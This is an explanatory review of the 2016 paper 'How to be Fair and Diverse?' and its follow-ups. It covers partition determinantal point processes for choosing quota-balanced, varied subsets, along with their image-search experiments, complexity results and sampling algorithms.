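# "How to be Fair and Diverse?" (Celis, Deshpande, Kathuria and Vishnoi, 2016): fair and diverse subset selection as a sampling problem

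## The question in 2016 and the definition the paper proposed

In October 2016, four computer scientists, L. Elisa Celis, Amit Deshpande, Tarun Kathuria and Nisheeth Vishnoi, posted a short paper titled *How to be Fair and Diverse?* It concerns subset selection, the task of choosing a small set of items from a large dataset. A search engine does this when it fills its first page with forty pictures out of millions. An engineer does it when training a model on a sample because using the whole dataset would cost too much. People generally want the subset to be varied, so that it covers the range of the dataset. Celis and her colleagues asked whether it could also be fair to groups such as women and men. They proposed a random sampling method that fixes in advance how many items must come from each group, then draws from the sets that meet those numbers, giving more varied sets a higher chance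 of selection.

Celis and Vishnoi worked at EPFL in Lausanne, and Deshpande and Kathuria at Microsoft Research in India. They wrote the paper for the third workshop on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning (FAT/ML), held in New York on 18 November 2016. FAT/ML's *CALL FOR PAPERS* (2016) limited contributions to four pages plus references and allowed authors to publish the work again elsewhere. The four later did so at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. Their project page, Controlling Bias, lists both the workshop paper and the enlarged ICML version, *Fair and Diverse DPP-based Data Summarization* by Celis, Keswani and colleagues (2018), which explains much that did not fit in four pages.

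"How to be Fair and Diverse?" gives two reasons to care about sampling. Sometimes the sample is the end product that people see, and there may be legal, political or moral grounds for wanting it to be fair. In other cases the sample is used to train a model, and bias in the sample can carry over to the model.

For the first case, the 2018 version uses the well-known example of Google's image results for "CEO", where women made up 11 percent of the people in the top 100 images, against a true share of 27 percent. The figures come from Kay, Matuszek and Munson's *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, presented at a conference in April 2015. The three downloaded the top 100 images for 96 occupations in July 2013, paid workers to label the people by gender, kept the 45 occupations with reliable labels, and compared the results with US labour statistics.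 The gap for "CEO" was among the larger ones. According to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), the two shares were within five percentage points of each other for nearly half of the occupations, and on average an occupation with 50 percent women would show about 45 percent in the images. The researchers also showed volunteers doctored result pages, which accounted for about 7 percent of the volunteers' later estimates of how many women worked in a job. The average bias was therefore modest, with some large exceptions, and the measured effect on viewers was small and short-term. The experiment did not test whether many small exposures add up.

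### Variety as volume

The first step in defining "varied" precisely is to describe each item with a feature vector, which is a list of numbers. For a picture, the numbers might record how often different shapes and textures occur in it. A vector of two or three numbers can be drawn as an arrow in the plane or in space. Real feature vectors often have a hundred entries or more, but the same geometry applies. Similar items have arrows that point in nearly the same direction.

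Two arrows form a parallelogram. Its area is largest when the arrows are at right angles and shrinks to zero as they approach the same direction. Three arrows form a slanted box, which has zero volume when one arrow lies in the plane of the other two, even if no two of them point the same way. Volume therefore reflects redundancy that comparing items two at a time could miss.

The square of this volume is a determinant. The inner products of every pair of vectors (multiply matching entries and add up the results) form a square table K, often called the kernel. For a set S, the smaller table K_S,S contains only the rows and columns that belong to its items, and its determinant is the squared volume for S. For two vectors of length one with inner product c, the determinant is 1 − c². For larger sets, Celis and colleagues use an equivalent formula that is easier to picture. It takes the items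 one at a time, keeps only the part of each vector at right angles to all the earlier ones, and multiplies the squared lengths of these parts. A near-copy of an earlier item has almost nothing left, so it brings the product close to zero.

In practice, an item can gain weight just because its vector is long, since longer vectors produce more volume. A set with more items than the data has independent directions always has zero volume. The 2018 version acknowledges that someone has to choose vectors whose geometry matches what people mean by variety.

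A determinantal point process, or DPP, is a random choice of subset in which each set's probability is proportional to its determinant. Once an item is in the set, similar items are less likely to be included. The same family of distributions describes fermions, particles such as electrons that keep apart from one another in a similar way. A k-DPP is a DPP restricted to sets of exactly k items, so a set's probability is its determinant divided by the sum of the determinants of all sets of that size. Researchers had already used such sampling before 2016 to summarise documents and place sensors.

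### Two measures of diversity

The central idea of the October paper is that fairness is itself a kind of diversity, which one measures in a different place. Ordinary diversity lies in feature space. Fairness is diversity over sensitive attributes, meaning properties such as gender or race that divide the dataset into groups. The authors gave each its own measure:

- Geometric diversity, G(S) = det(K_S,S), the squared volume just described.
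- A fairness index, D(S) = −Σ s_i log s_i, where s_i is the share of S that comes from group i.

The second formula is Shannon entropy, the standard measure in information theory of how evenly something is spread. With two groups and natural logarithms, it runs from 0, when the whole set comes from one group, to 0.69 for an even split. A "CEO" page with 11 women and 89 men scores 0.35, as does one with 89 women and 11 men. A page with 27 women, their true share of the profession, scores 0.58, still below the even split. D therefore measures evenness rather than accuracy, and would be the wrong measure for anyone who thinks search results should mirror the profession. In 2018 Celis and colleagues replaced entropy with a measure of how far a sample diverges from a target that the user names, which may be an even split or the proportions of the dataset.

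An example with four items shows that neither kind of diversity guarantees the other. Group A consists of a1 = (1, 0) and a2 = (0, 1), and group B consists of b1 = (1, 0) and b2 = (0.6, 0.8). All four vectors have length one, and a1 and b1 are identical, as if a portrait of a man and a portrait of a woman had the same feature vector. The task is to choose two of the four items.

The vectors for a1 and a2 are at right angles, so G is 1, the maximum, but both items come from group A, so D is 0. The pair a1, b1 has one item from each group, which gives the highest possible D, but its two vectors are identical, so G is 0. The pair a2, b1 reaches the maximum on both measures. D depends only on the group labels and G only on the vectors, so neither determines the other. If the features closely tracked the groups, a varied sample would tend to be mixed too, but they may not.

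### Drawing under quotas

D and G can favour different sets. Celis et al. treat fairness as a condition and variety as a preference among the sets that meet it, rather than maximising a weighted combination of D and G. They split the dataset into disjoint parts, one for each group, and give each part i a quota k_i, the number of items that must come from it. The quotas add up to k. A partition DPP, or P-DPP, is the k-DPP restricted to sets that meet every quota exactly. Each such set has a probability proportional to G(S), and every other set has probability zero.

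A more obvious way to meet quotas, which the paper used as a baseline, is to run a separate DPP inside each group, with k_i items from group i, and join the results. This method, the k_i-DPP, also always meets the quotas. Its weakness is that it draws each group's items independently of the items drawn from other groups.

With the four items above and a quota of one per group, the three methods give the following probabilities.

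| Pair | Groups | Squared volume | k-DPP | P-DPP | k_i-DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | A only | 1 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| b1, b2 | B only | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| a1, b1 | mixed | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| a1, b2 | mixed | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| a2, b1 | mixed | 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| a2, b2 | mixed | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.25 |

The squared volumes add up to 3.64, and the two one-group pairs contribute 1.64 of that. The k-DPP therefore returns a pair from a single group 45 percent of the time. It avoids the identical pair, but it has no information about groups, so it can still leave one out.

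The k_i-DPP fails in the opposite way. It picks one item from each group independently, with probability proportional to squared length. All the lengths are equal, so each mixed pair has probability 1/4, including a1 and b1, which are identical. The P-DPP gives each mixed pair a probability equal to its squared volume divided by 2, the sum of the squared volumes of all the mixed pairs. It returns the most diverse pair half the time and never returns a1 and b1.

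The P-DPP preserves the k-DPP's relative odds among the pairs it allows. For example, the pair a2, b1 is about one and a half times as likely as a1, b2 under both. Celis and colleagues used this property to justify the definition. Many distributions meet the quotas, and they wanted the one closest to the k-DPP. They measured closeness by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which takes the logarithm of the ratio of each set's probability under the new distribution to its probability under the k-DPP, then averages these logarithms, weighting by the new distribution. They proved that the P-DPP has the smallest divergence of any distribution that meets the quotas.

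For any distribution that meets the quotas, the divergence from the k-DPP is the sum of two terms. The first is the distribution's divergence from the P-DPP, which is zero for the P-DPP itself and positive for every other distribution. The second depends only on the probability that a sample from the k-DPP meets the quotas, so it is the same for every distribution that meets them. The P-DPP therefore has the smallest divergence. In the example, its divergence is log(3.64/2), about 0.60, while the k_i-DPP's is infinite because it assigns a quarter of its probability to a pair that has probability zero under the k-DPP.

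A naive way to sample from a P-DPP is therefore to draw sets from the k-DPP and discard any that miss the quotas. That would work here, where 55 percent of draws qualify, but it is impractical when qualifying sets are rare. Efficient sampling turned out to be the hard part of the proposal.

### An older definition with a new use

The October paper presents the P-DPP as novel, but two of its authors had defined the same object in July 2016. Kathuria and Deshpande (2016), in *On Sampling and Greedy MAP Inference of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes*, described a "Partition-DPP", a DPP conditioned on having k_1 items from the first part, k_2 from the second and so on. They also compared it with the same two alternatives, the plain k-DPP and separate k_i-DPPs.

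The paper was motivated by two image selection problems rather than by fairness between groups of people. The first was an image search for "jaguar", which can mean the animal, the car or the car company's logo. Animals and cars dominated the top results, and a k-DPP on image features was unlikely to select the logo because it looks much like the animal. The second was a database of faces under different lighting, for a user who wants distinct people and a chosen mix of light and dark pictures. In both cases, the parts of the partition represent information that someone has but that is missing from the feature vectors.

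Kathuria and Deshpande ran eight small trials on the Yale face database. In each, they used a k-DPP to draw six pictures from a set showing eight people under three levels of light. An even spread would have meant two pictures from each level, but only one of the eight draws achieved this. In total, 23 of the 48 pictures drawn were well lit, where an even spread would have given 16. They attributed this to the features, which seemed to favour well-lit faces. Eight draws are few, but the mechanism is plausible, and it is the one that would matter for gender, because a method that takes no account of groups can still favour one of them if the features do.

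In another test they took nine pictures with the labels sky, sun and tree, and copied each picture into the part for every label it had. Separate k_i-DPPs then often chose the same picture more than once, which is the a1, b1 problem with real data. A Partition-DPP cannot do this, because any set containing two copies of a picture has zero volume. It protects less against duplicates whose features differ. The Yale features for a bright and a dark picture of one person were sometimes quite different, so the same face could appear twice.

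The October paper kept the same mathematical object but let the parts be sensitive attributes. It applied the object to a different question, using the index D to measure one side of the answer, and claimed that fairness and variety are the same sort of thing in two spaces. This is a real contribution, but a smaller one than the word "novel" suggests.

### The quotas as an input

The workshop's organisers had listed "Who decides what counts as fair when fairness becomes a machine learning objective?" among their topics. With a P-DPP, whoever sets the quotas decides. Celis and colleagues say they do not fix one notion of fairness, and they regard this as a strength because fairness can mean different things in different settings. For example, the quotas can give proportional representation, where each group's quota is k times its share of the dataset, or equal representation, where each group's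 quota is k divided by the number of groups. Some defend equal representation as a way to reverse the effects of past bias.

Suppose the pool of pictures for the "CEO" search is 11 percent women and the page shows 100 people. Proportional quotas would put 11 women on the page, which is the result people complained about. Equal quotas would put 50. Neither rule gives 27, the number that would match the true share of women in the profession, because the dataset need not reflect that share. A user who wants 27 has to know the number and enter it. The sampling method doesn't determine which of the three pages is fair.

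The scheme also assumes that every item belongs to exactly one known group. Setting quotas for gender and race together requires a separate part for each combination, and the number of parts grows quickly as attributes are added.

A quota controls how many people of each group appear, but not how the pictures portray them. Kay and colleagues found that images of people who defied the stereotype of an occupation tended to look less professional and more inappropriate than the rest. Many of the top results for "female construction worker" were models in skimpy costumes and hard hats. A P-DPP with equal quotas would draw its women from the same pool, and such pictures might well score higher on G because they look unlike the others.

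## The 2016 experiments on image search results

Celis et al. (2016) ran four Google image searches ("Scientist Male", "Scientist Female", "Painter Male" and "Painter Female") to test how much quotas reduce variety in practice. They kept the top 200 distinct images from each search, limited to medium-sized JPEG files that passed the strictest Safe Search filter. The 400 scientist images formed one dataset, the 400 painter images another, and all 800 together a third. The search terms served as labels, so any image from the "Scientist Female" search counted as a picture of a woman scientist.

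### What counted as variety

The feature vectors came from SIFT, a standard computer vision method that describes small patches of an image, using 128 numbers per patch to record how brightness changes across it. Celis et al. pooled the patch descriptions, took a subsample of 36,000 and sorted these into 256 clusters of similar patches. Such clusters are often called visual words, because the next step resembles counting the words in a document. A picture's feature vector is a list of 256 numbers giving the relative frequency of each visual word. It doesn't record a patch's colour or where in the picture it was, so the background counts as much as the face. Two pictures are similar by this measure if they contain the same kinds of edges and textures in the same proportions.

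The procedure came from *k-DPPs* (Kulesza and Taskar, 2011), which introduced the k-DPP and tried it on Google pictures of cars, cities and dogs. Kulesza and Taskar used colour and a description of the overall scene as well as SIFT, and they tested their method against human judgement. Workers saw five pictures and chose which of two others was less like them. Five workers answered each question, and at least four agreed only about half the time. The 2016 experiments used only SIFT and did not ask people whether the samples looked varied.

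SIFT features capture only some of what people notice in images. *Learning the Parameters of Determinantal Point Process Kernels* (2014) compared Google's top six images with sets that people had helped to complete. Colour had more weight in people's choices for cars and dogs, and SIFT features had more for cities. Kathuria and Deshpande had written that SIFT features capture lighting poorly and are appealing because they are quick to compute. A high G in these experiments therefore means a wide range of edges and textures, which may not look varied to someone using a search engine.

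### Four samplers and an unexplained scale

Celis and colleagues compared the P-DPP with the k-DPP, the k_i-DPP and uniform sampling, which gives every set of k pictures the same chance of being chosen. They drew the DPP samples with a Markov chain, a step-by-step random method that seemed faster than the exact algorithms. They repeated each experiment 100 times and plotted the average D and the average logarithm of G. They used paired one-sided t-tests to check whether one sampler's average lead over another was larger than the variation between repetitions would be likely to produce by chance.

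"How to be Fair and Diverse?" gives the best possible D as 2 for two groups and 4 for four groups, but these numbers don't match its definition of D as Shannon entropy. The entropy of an even split is 1 for two groups and 2 for four with logarithms to base 2, and lower with natural logarithms. The exponential of entropy does give 2 and 4. Ecologists use it as the effective number of species. Here it would be the effective number of groups, so a set that scores 2 is as mixed as one split evenly between two groups.

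The inverse of Simpson's index (1 divided by the sum of the squared shares) also fits, since it too equals 2 and 4 for even splits. "How to be Fair and Diverse?" cites Edward Simpson's 1949 article on measuring diversity as the source of the index, but does not explain the difference. The difference probably has little effect on the conclusions, because taking the exponential never changes which of two sets scores higher, although it could slightly shift a comparison of averages.

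### Equal quotas from a balanced pool

The first experiment used the 400 scientists, with sample sizes from 20 to 100 and half of every sample reserved for each gender. These quotas guarantee a perfect D for the P-DPP and the k_i-DPP, so only the quotas' effect on G remained to be tested.

The fairness constraints did not detectably reduce the P-DPP's diversity. Its G did not differ significantly from the k-DPP's, and both were significantly more diverse than uniform sampling and the k_i-DPP. The tests could have missed a small loss of diversity, but 100 repetitions would probably have revealed a large one. The k_i-DPP did worse because, as in the four-item example, it can choose a man and a woman whose pictures look alike. Celis and colleagues report very similar results for the painters, with the same differences significant.

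The methods with quotas scored significantly higher on fairness than the two without. The margin over uniform sampling cannot have been large, because half the pool was women. A uniform sample of 40 contains 20 women on average, with a standard deviation of about 3, and even a split of 23 to 17 gives 1.98 effective groups out of 2.

The k-DPP was significantly less fair than uniform sampling, so selecting for variety had moved the samples away from an even split. One group's pictures probably varied more in their edges and textures, as the well-lit faces seem to have done in Kathuria and Deshpande's earlier trial. D does not indicate whether the k-DPP drew too many men or too many women.

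Selecting for variety does not always have this effect. In *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization*, Celis and Keswani (2019) used Google images for 96 occupations to test a method that looks for the set with the largest determinant. On average, 39 percent of the images it selected went against the occupation's gender stereotype, for example by showing a woman in a job that mostly men do, compared with 30 percent in Google's own results. This was still short of an even split, and Celis and Keswani pointed out that the determinant also spreads a selection over irrelevant features such as background colour.

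### Quotas for gender, fairness for gender and profession

The second experiment tested what happens to an attribute that the sampler has no information about. It used all 800 pictures and samples of 10 to 50, kept the equal quotas for gender, set none for profession, and measured D over all four combinations.

No method reached the maximum of 4. The P-DPP scored significantly higher than the other three, and the k_i-DPP came last, below even uniform sampling. This is surprising at first, since the k_i-DPP always selects a perfectly gender-balanced set, which uniform sampling usually doesn't.

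Entropy over the four combinations is the entropy of the gender split plus the average entropy of the profession split within each gender. The k_i-DPP always has the maximum gender entropy, so its loss must come from an uneven split between scientists and painters among the women, the men or both. The P-DPP had the same gender quotas but split the professions more evenly. One plausible explanation is that it takes into account similarities between pictures of men and pictures of women. Once a sample contains several similar studio scenes, another adds little volume, whether it shows a man or a woman. The k_i-DPP uses a separate DPP for each gender, so both can fill up with the same kind of scene.

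On G, the P-DPP and the k-DPP were again comparable, and both beat uniform sampling. The P-DPP's average was higher than the k_i-DPP's, but not significantly. Celis and colleagues attribute the lack of a significant difference to the smaller samples and larger dataset, which make near-copies across genders less of a problem.

Celis et al. concluded that the P-DPP works "even when some of the underlying attributes are unknown." The experiment supports a narrower claim, because profession was evenly balanced in the pool, and scientists and painters are likely to appear in different surroundings, which SIFT features can register. The features would not help diversify results by an attribute they barely capture, and they might not help enough with one that is rare in the pool.

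### When one group is scarce

In the third experiment, Celis et al. kept all 400 pictures of women and a random selection of the pictures of men, redrawn for each repetition, so that men made up between 10 and 50 percent of the dataset. Every sample had 40 pictures, with quotas of 20 women and 20 men however few men remained in the dataset. They again measured D over the four combinations of gender and profession.

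At the low end of the range, where men make up 10 percent of the dataset, about 44 pictures of men remain alongside 400 of women. A proportional sample of 40 would have 4 men and 36 women, or at most 2.8 effective groups out of 4. The fairness of uniform sampling and the k-DPP fell sharply as men became scarcer, while that of the P-DPP and the k_i-DPP stayed relatively stable. The P-DPP was significantly fairer than the other three methods.

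This time the quotas detectably reduced diversity, and the k-DPP was significantly more diverse than the P-DPP. The P-DPP has to take nearly half of the 44 remaining men, and so small a group soon runs out of pictures that would still add much volume. The k-DPP can choose from the 400 women instead. Celis and colleagues expected the gap to close if the smaller group had more pictures, even at the same proportion, but they did not test this. Choosing 20 varied pictures from 400 men should be easier than choosing them from 44, even if the dataset also contained 3,600 women.

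They still called the P-DPP the "best of both worlds", because its diversity declined gradually while the k-DPP's fairness dropped fast. But fairness is measured in effective groups and diversity in the logarithm of a volume, so the two losses can't be compared directly, and whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much the user cares about each. The size of either loss is also hard to judge, because the paper shows the results only as plots.

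The experiment simplifies the problem that motivated it. Celis et al. removed men at random, so those who remained were a representative sample of the original 400. In a real search for "CEO", women are the scarce group, and the few pictures of them may be unusual in other ways.

Celis and colleagues repeated this experiment for the 2018 version of the paper, with several changes.

| | 2016 | 2018 |
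|---|---|---|
| Visual words | 256 | 128 |
| Repetitions | 100 | 200 |
| Drawing the samples | Markov chain | Sample and Project, a fast approximate method |
| Fairness measure | D (higher is fairer) | Divergence from an even split over the four combinations (lower is fairer) |
| P-DPP significantly fairer than | k-DPP, k_i-DPP, uniform | k-DPP, uniform |
| P-DPP significantly more diverse than | k_i-DPP, uniform | k_i-DPP, uniform |
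| k-DPP more diverse than P-DPP | Yes, significantly | Higher average, not significant |

The k-DPP's advantage in diversity had shrunk to a level the authors called negligible. Doubling the repetitions normally makes a gap easier to detect, so a shortage of draws is an unlikely explanation. But the features and the sampling method had both changed, and either could be responsible. Sample and Project only approximates the intended distributions, so its k-DPP samples may have been less varied than they should have been. The Markov chain used in 2016 was also a heuristic, so it is hard to say which result is closer to the truth. The quotas seem to reduce diversity on these pictures so little that technical choices like these can decide whether a test detects the loss.

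### One collection, labelled by its search terms

Both papers link to the same collection of pictures, so the 2018 rerun did not test new material. The t-tests indicate that the significant differences are unlikely to be due to chance in the random sampling from that collection. They do not show whether the differences would hold for pictures of nurses or chief executives, or for pictures described by other features, and more repetitions would not change that. In 2016 Celis and colleagues named other types of data as future work. They later published code for the 2018 version, including a script that runs the image experiment, so other researchers can at least vary the settings.

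The labels are a further weakness, because they record which search returned a picture, not who is in it. A picture from the search "Scientist Female" may show a man, a mixed group or a cartoon and still count towards the women's quota. Celis and Keswani asked crowd workers to label the main person in the top 100 Google images for each of their 96 occupations. Three workers looked at each picture, and a majority chose "male" or "female" for only about 61 percent of them. Those searches did not include a gender, so the results for "Scientist Female" may well be more accurate, but nobody reported checking them. A perfect D in the first experiment therefore means that half of the pictures came from each search, which doesn't guarantee that half of the people were women.

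Wrong labels can undo much of a quota's effect. In one of their comparisons, Celis and Keswani used software to label the occupation pictures by gender, then selected equal numbers labelled male and female. The software was wrong about 30 percent of the time, so on average only 36 percent of the selected pictures went against the stereotype, instead of the 50 percent that correct labels would have produced. On a dataset of celebrity portraits, where the software was 95 percent accurate, the same method produced an even split.

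All of these experiments evaluate the sample as something for people to look at, so they offer no evidence on the paper's other concern, bias in models trained on a sample. Celis, Deshpande, Kathuria and Vishnoi trained no model on their samples in 2016 and left the question to future work. In 2018, Celis and colleagues still listed the effect of a fairer sampler on a trained model's accuracy and bias as an open question.

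## Sampling under quotas: what was proved from 2016 on

The 2016 and 2018 experiments used two different shortcuts because the only exact method for sampling from a P-DPP was too slow for them. Theorists have since established fairly precisely when fast sampling is possible. It depends mostly on the number of groups.

### An exact method for a few groups

To give each set its correct probability, an exact sampler needs the sum of the squared volumes of all the sets that meet the quotas. Listing the sets is impractical, since there are more than 10^54 ways to choose 20 women and 20 men from 200 pictures of each. In July 2016 Kathuria and Deshpande showed that the sum can be computed from a polynomial instead.

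An existing method for k-DPPs uses the characteristic polynomial of the kernel, det(K − xI), whose coefficients equal, up to sign, the sums of squared volumes over all sets of each size. Kathuria and Deshpande replaced the single x with a separate variable for each group, so that each coefficient gives the sum over sets with a particular number of items from each group.

The four authors of the workshop paper and Damian Straszak later used a version that is easier to read, because its exponents count the items chosen. Celis, Deshpande and colleagues (2017), in *On the Complexity of Constrained Determinantal Point Processes*, took the determinant of I + VᵀXV, where the rows of V are the feature vectors and X is a diagonal table holding each item's variable. For the four-item example, with x for group A and y for group B, the result is

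1 + 2x + 2y + x² + 2xy + 0.64y².

The term 2xy covers the pairs with one item from each group, whose squared volumes add up to 2. The terms x² and 0.64y² come from the two pairs whose items share a group.

The sampler picks items one at a time. It weights each candidate by the total squared volume of the valid sets that contain both the candidate and everything picked so far. This total is a coefficient of another such polynomial. In the example, a1 starts with a weight of 0.64, a2 with 1.36, and b1 and b2 with 1 each. The weight of a1 is low because b1 duplicates it, so only the pair of a1 and b2 contributes.

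Most of the computation goes into finding the coefficients. Kathuria and Deshpande evaluated the polynomial at many points and solved for all of its coefficients, although each step needs only one. There are up to 40,401 coefficients for two groups of 200 pictures, and up to about 1.6 billion for four groups of 200. With m items and p groups, the running time grows as m^O(p), where the exponent rises in proportion to p.

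In their timing tests, drawing 10 items from each of two groups of 24 took 133 seconds, compared with 5 seconds for a k-DPP. With quotas of 5, sampling from 48 items took almost eleven times as long as sampling from 30. They considered the running time reasonable for the datasets of 50 to 200 items typical of earlier DPP work, but with four groups, sampling already took far too long at around 50 items. The workshop experiments needed hundreds of draws from up to 800 pictures.

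### Many groups and mixed discriminants

The exact method runs in polynomial time for any fixed number of groups. In 2017 Celis and colleagues showed that an exact polynomial-time method is unlikely to exist for an arbitrary number of groups, because the problem is then equivalent to computing mixed discriminants.

The mixed discriminant of n symmetric n×n matrices A_1, …, A_n is the coefficient of x_1x_2⋯x_n in det(x_1A_1 + … + x_nA_n). The relevant matrices are positive semidefinite, which means that each is a sum of terms vvᵀ, where v is a vector and vvᵀ is the matrix whose (i, j) entry is v_iv_j.

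Suppose there are n groups, each with a quota of one, and feature vectors with n entries. If A_i is the sum of vvᵀ over the vectors in group i, the mixed discriminant of A_1, …, A_n equals the sum that the exact sampler needs. In the four-item example it is 2. Every positive semidefinite matrix is a sum of terms vvᵀ, so a fast method for P-DPP sums would also compute the mixed discriminant of any n such matrices. The reduction also works in the other direction, where repeating a group's matrix represents a larger quota.

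Computing mixed discriminants is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. In the special case where each feature vector lies along a coordinate axis, a valid set with nonzero volume has one item per group and no two items on the same axis. Counting such sets is the same as counting the ways to give each worker a different job when each can do only some of the jobs, which is a classic #P-hard problem.

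The hardness proof concerns computing the sum exactly, but a fast sampler would yield only a close estimate of it. Fast and accurate estimates exist for the assignment problem. For mixed discriminants in general, the best polynomial-time methods could be wrong by an exponentially large factor, and Celis and colleagues cited evidence that no good polynomial-time method exists. An efficient approximate sampler that works for any number of groups would therefore be very surprising.

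Four years later, in *Computational Complexity of Normalizing Constants for the Product of Determinantal Point Processes*, Ohsaka and Matsuoka (2021) still doubted that an efficient approximation exists, but they found an exception for data with few independent directions. They multiplied a set's determinant by a second determinant, which can encode quotas. For a quota of one item per group, the second matrix has a 1 wherever two items share a group and a 0 elsewhere, so its determinant is zero for any set with two items from one group. If neither matrix has more than r independent directions, summing these products over all sets takes r^O(r) steps times a fixed power of m, which no longer rises with the number of groups. But r must be at least the sample size, and for a sample of 40 items, r^r is at least 40^40, or about 10^64, so this helps only with very small samples.

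### The Markov chain behind the 2016 results

The workshop paper used a Markov chain that changes one item at a time. It starts from a greedily built set that meets the quotas and has a large volume. At each step, it randomly picks one item in the set and one outside it. If swapping them would break a quota, the chain stays at the current set S. Otherwise it moves to the new set T with probability ½ · min(1, G(T)/G(S)), where G is the squared volume. After enough steps, the chain should visit each valid set in proportion to G. Celis and colleagues wrote only that they ran it for "a suitable number of iterations".

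Celis and her co-authors adapted their Markov chain from one for k-DPPs that Nima Anari, Shayan Oveis Gharan and Alireza Rezaei had analysed earlier in 2016. The earlier proof that the chain converges quickly requires the distribution to be strongly Rayleigh, a strong form of negative dependence under which, among other things, including one item never makes another more likely. k-DPPs have this property, but a P-DPP with two or more groups may not.

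A small change to the four-item example, made here for illustration, shows how sampling under quotas can fail. Let a1 and b1 both be (1, 0), and let a2 and b2 both be (0, 1), again with a quota of one per group. Only two valid pairs have nonzero volume: a1, b2 and a2, b1. Each should come up half the time. But the chain can move between them by single swaps only through a1, b1 or a2, b2, which have zero volume, so it never leaves its starting pair. Negative dependence also fails, because b2 has probability one half overall but is certain once a1 is in the set.

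With the original b2 = (0.6, 0.8), the chain can move between regions through the set a2, b2, whose squared volume is 0.36. Real pictures are more like this case, since exact copies are rare. Near-copies can still slow the chain down because the sets connecting regions become very improbable. In 2018 Celis and colleagues acknowledged that the chain fails on specially constructed data but reported that it seemed to work well in practice.

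### Sample and Project

The 2018 version replaced the chain with a faster method that follows the formula for volume described earlier, in which each item contributes only the part of its vector at right angles to the items before it. The algorithm, Sample and Project, works as follows:

1. Choose any group whose quota is not yet full.
2. Draw one item from that group, with probability proportional to the squared length of its current vector.
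3. Replace every vector in the dataset with its part at right angles to the vector just drawn.
4. Repeat until all the quotas are full.

For m items with n features each and a sample of k items, this takes O(mnk) time, or roughly one pass through the data for each item drawn. With 800 pictures, 128 features and a sample of 40, mnk is about 4 million, while the mk⁴ term in the proven bound for the k-DPP chain is about 2 billion.

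The speed comes at the cost of accuracy. In the original four-item example, starting from group A, the algorithm picks a1 or a2 with equal probability. After a1, nothing is left of b1, so b2 is certain. After a2, the squared lengths are 1 for b1 and 0.36 for b2. The pairs then have these probabilities:

| Pair | P-DPP | Sample and Project, starting from A |
|---|---|---|
| a1, b2 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| a2, b1 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
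| a2, b2 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The identical pair a1, b1 never appears, but the most diverse pair is no longer the most likely. At the first draw, the exact sampler would account for a1 having only one useful partner, whereas Sample and Project uses only the lengths of the vectors. The order of the groups also affects the probabilities. Starting from group B gives exactly the right probabilities in this example, but the algorithm has no rule for choosing the better order.

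Celis and colleagues proved a limit on the sampling error when the partition of the data into groups is β-balanced. The singular values of a dataset measure its spread along its main directions, from widest to narrowest. A partition is β-balanced if each singular value of every group is at least 1/β times the corresponding singular value of the whole dataset, so each group must itself be varied. Under this condition, no set comes up more than k_1! ⋯ k_p! · β^(2k) times as often as it should.

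The bound is very loose. In the four-item example, β² is 3.5 and the bound is 12.25, but no set appears more than 1.6 times as often as it should. With two groups, β is at least √2, so for quotas of 20 and 20 the bound allows a set to appear more than 10^48 times as often as it should, even on a perfectly balanced dataset. The theorem also puts no lower limit on how often a good set appears. Its more useful consequence is that, on balanced data, the algorithm never returns a set with zero volume.

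Without balance, an algorithm that fills one group's quota before the other's can fail badly. Suppose group A has one vector along each of 20 axes, group B has one along each of the first 10, and both quotas are 10. The only set with nonzero volume takes the last 10 axes from A and all of B. Filling A's quota first finds this set once in 184,756 attempts on average, but filling B's first finds it every time. Celis and colleagues argued that groups formed at random have a reasonable chance of being balanced if no single item is too unusual. Groups defined by gender or race are not random in this way if the items' features are related to gender or race.

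### The price of fairness

In 2018 Celis and colleagues gave the name "price of fairness" to the P-DPP's divergence from the k-DPP. This divergence depends only on the probability that a k-DPP sample meets the quotas, and is about 0.60 in the four-item example.

The price measures how much the quotas change the distribution, though its name suggests a loss of diversity. In the example, the average squared volume falls only from 0.81 under the k-DPP to 0.77 under the P-DPP. The price is high for quotas that a k-DPP would almost never meet by chance, even if they exclude no especially diverse sets.

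Celis and colleagues gave conditions under which the price of fairness is close to zero. The main one is that each group's singular values drop sharply after the first k_i, so group i has, in effect, only as many independent directions as its quota. Another item from that group beyond its quota then adds almost no volume, so a k-DPP meets the quotas nearly every time even though they are not imposed.

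A second condition limits the ratio between the largest singular value of any group and the smallest nonzero singular value of the whole dataset. The two conditions conflict if the dataset has more than k independent directions, where k is the number of items in the sample, because a drop as sharp as the first condition requires makes the smallest singular value too small for the second. The theorem therefore applies only to data with at most k independent directions, and does not explain the small losses of diversity in the experiments.

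A test on artificial data supports the intuition behind the theorem. Celis and colleagues took 200 random vectors, split one to two between two groups, and set a quota of 50 for each group. At first the k-DPP's samples were split about one to two, like the data. After the researchers divided the smaller singular values of each group by 150, the samples were almost always evenly split.

### The Adult records

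Besides pictures, the 2018 version used the Adult dataset, a collection of personal records common in fairness research. Celis and colleagues took 5,000 records at random and turned fields such as age, race and education into 50 numerical features. Any set of more than 50 records would have had zero volume, so they added products of pairs of features, for a total of 992. They drew sets of 400 records, with 100 repetitions, under either equal quotas or quotas proportional to the dataset. The table gives the average log G.

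| Quotas | k-DPP (no quotas) | P-DPP | k_i-DPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, equal | 489 | 490 | 410 |
| Gender, proportional | 489 | 482 | 409 |
| Race, equal | 487 | 476 | 366 |
| Race, proportional | 487 | 488 | 426 |

Individual samples varied by about 11 to 13 points for the k-DPP and the P-DPP, so over 100 repetitions a gap of one point is not meaningful, but gaps of 7 and 11 points are probably real. The accompanying text swaps equal and proportional quotas when it describes where the P-DPP matched the k-DPP.

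The 11 points lost with equal race quotas amount to about 3 percent of squared volume per item when spread over 400 items. The k_i-DPP lost 121 points, or about 26 percent per item. This is stronger evidence against sampling separately within groups than the image experiments provided, and it comes from a different kind of data.

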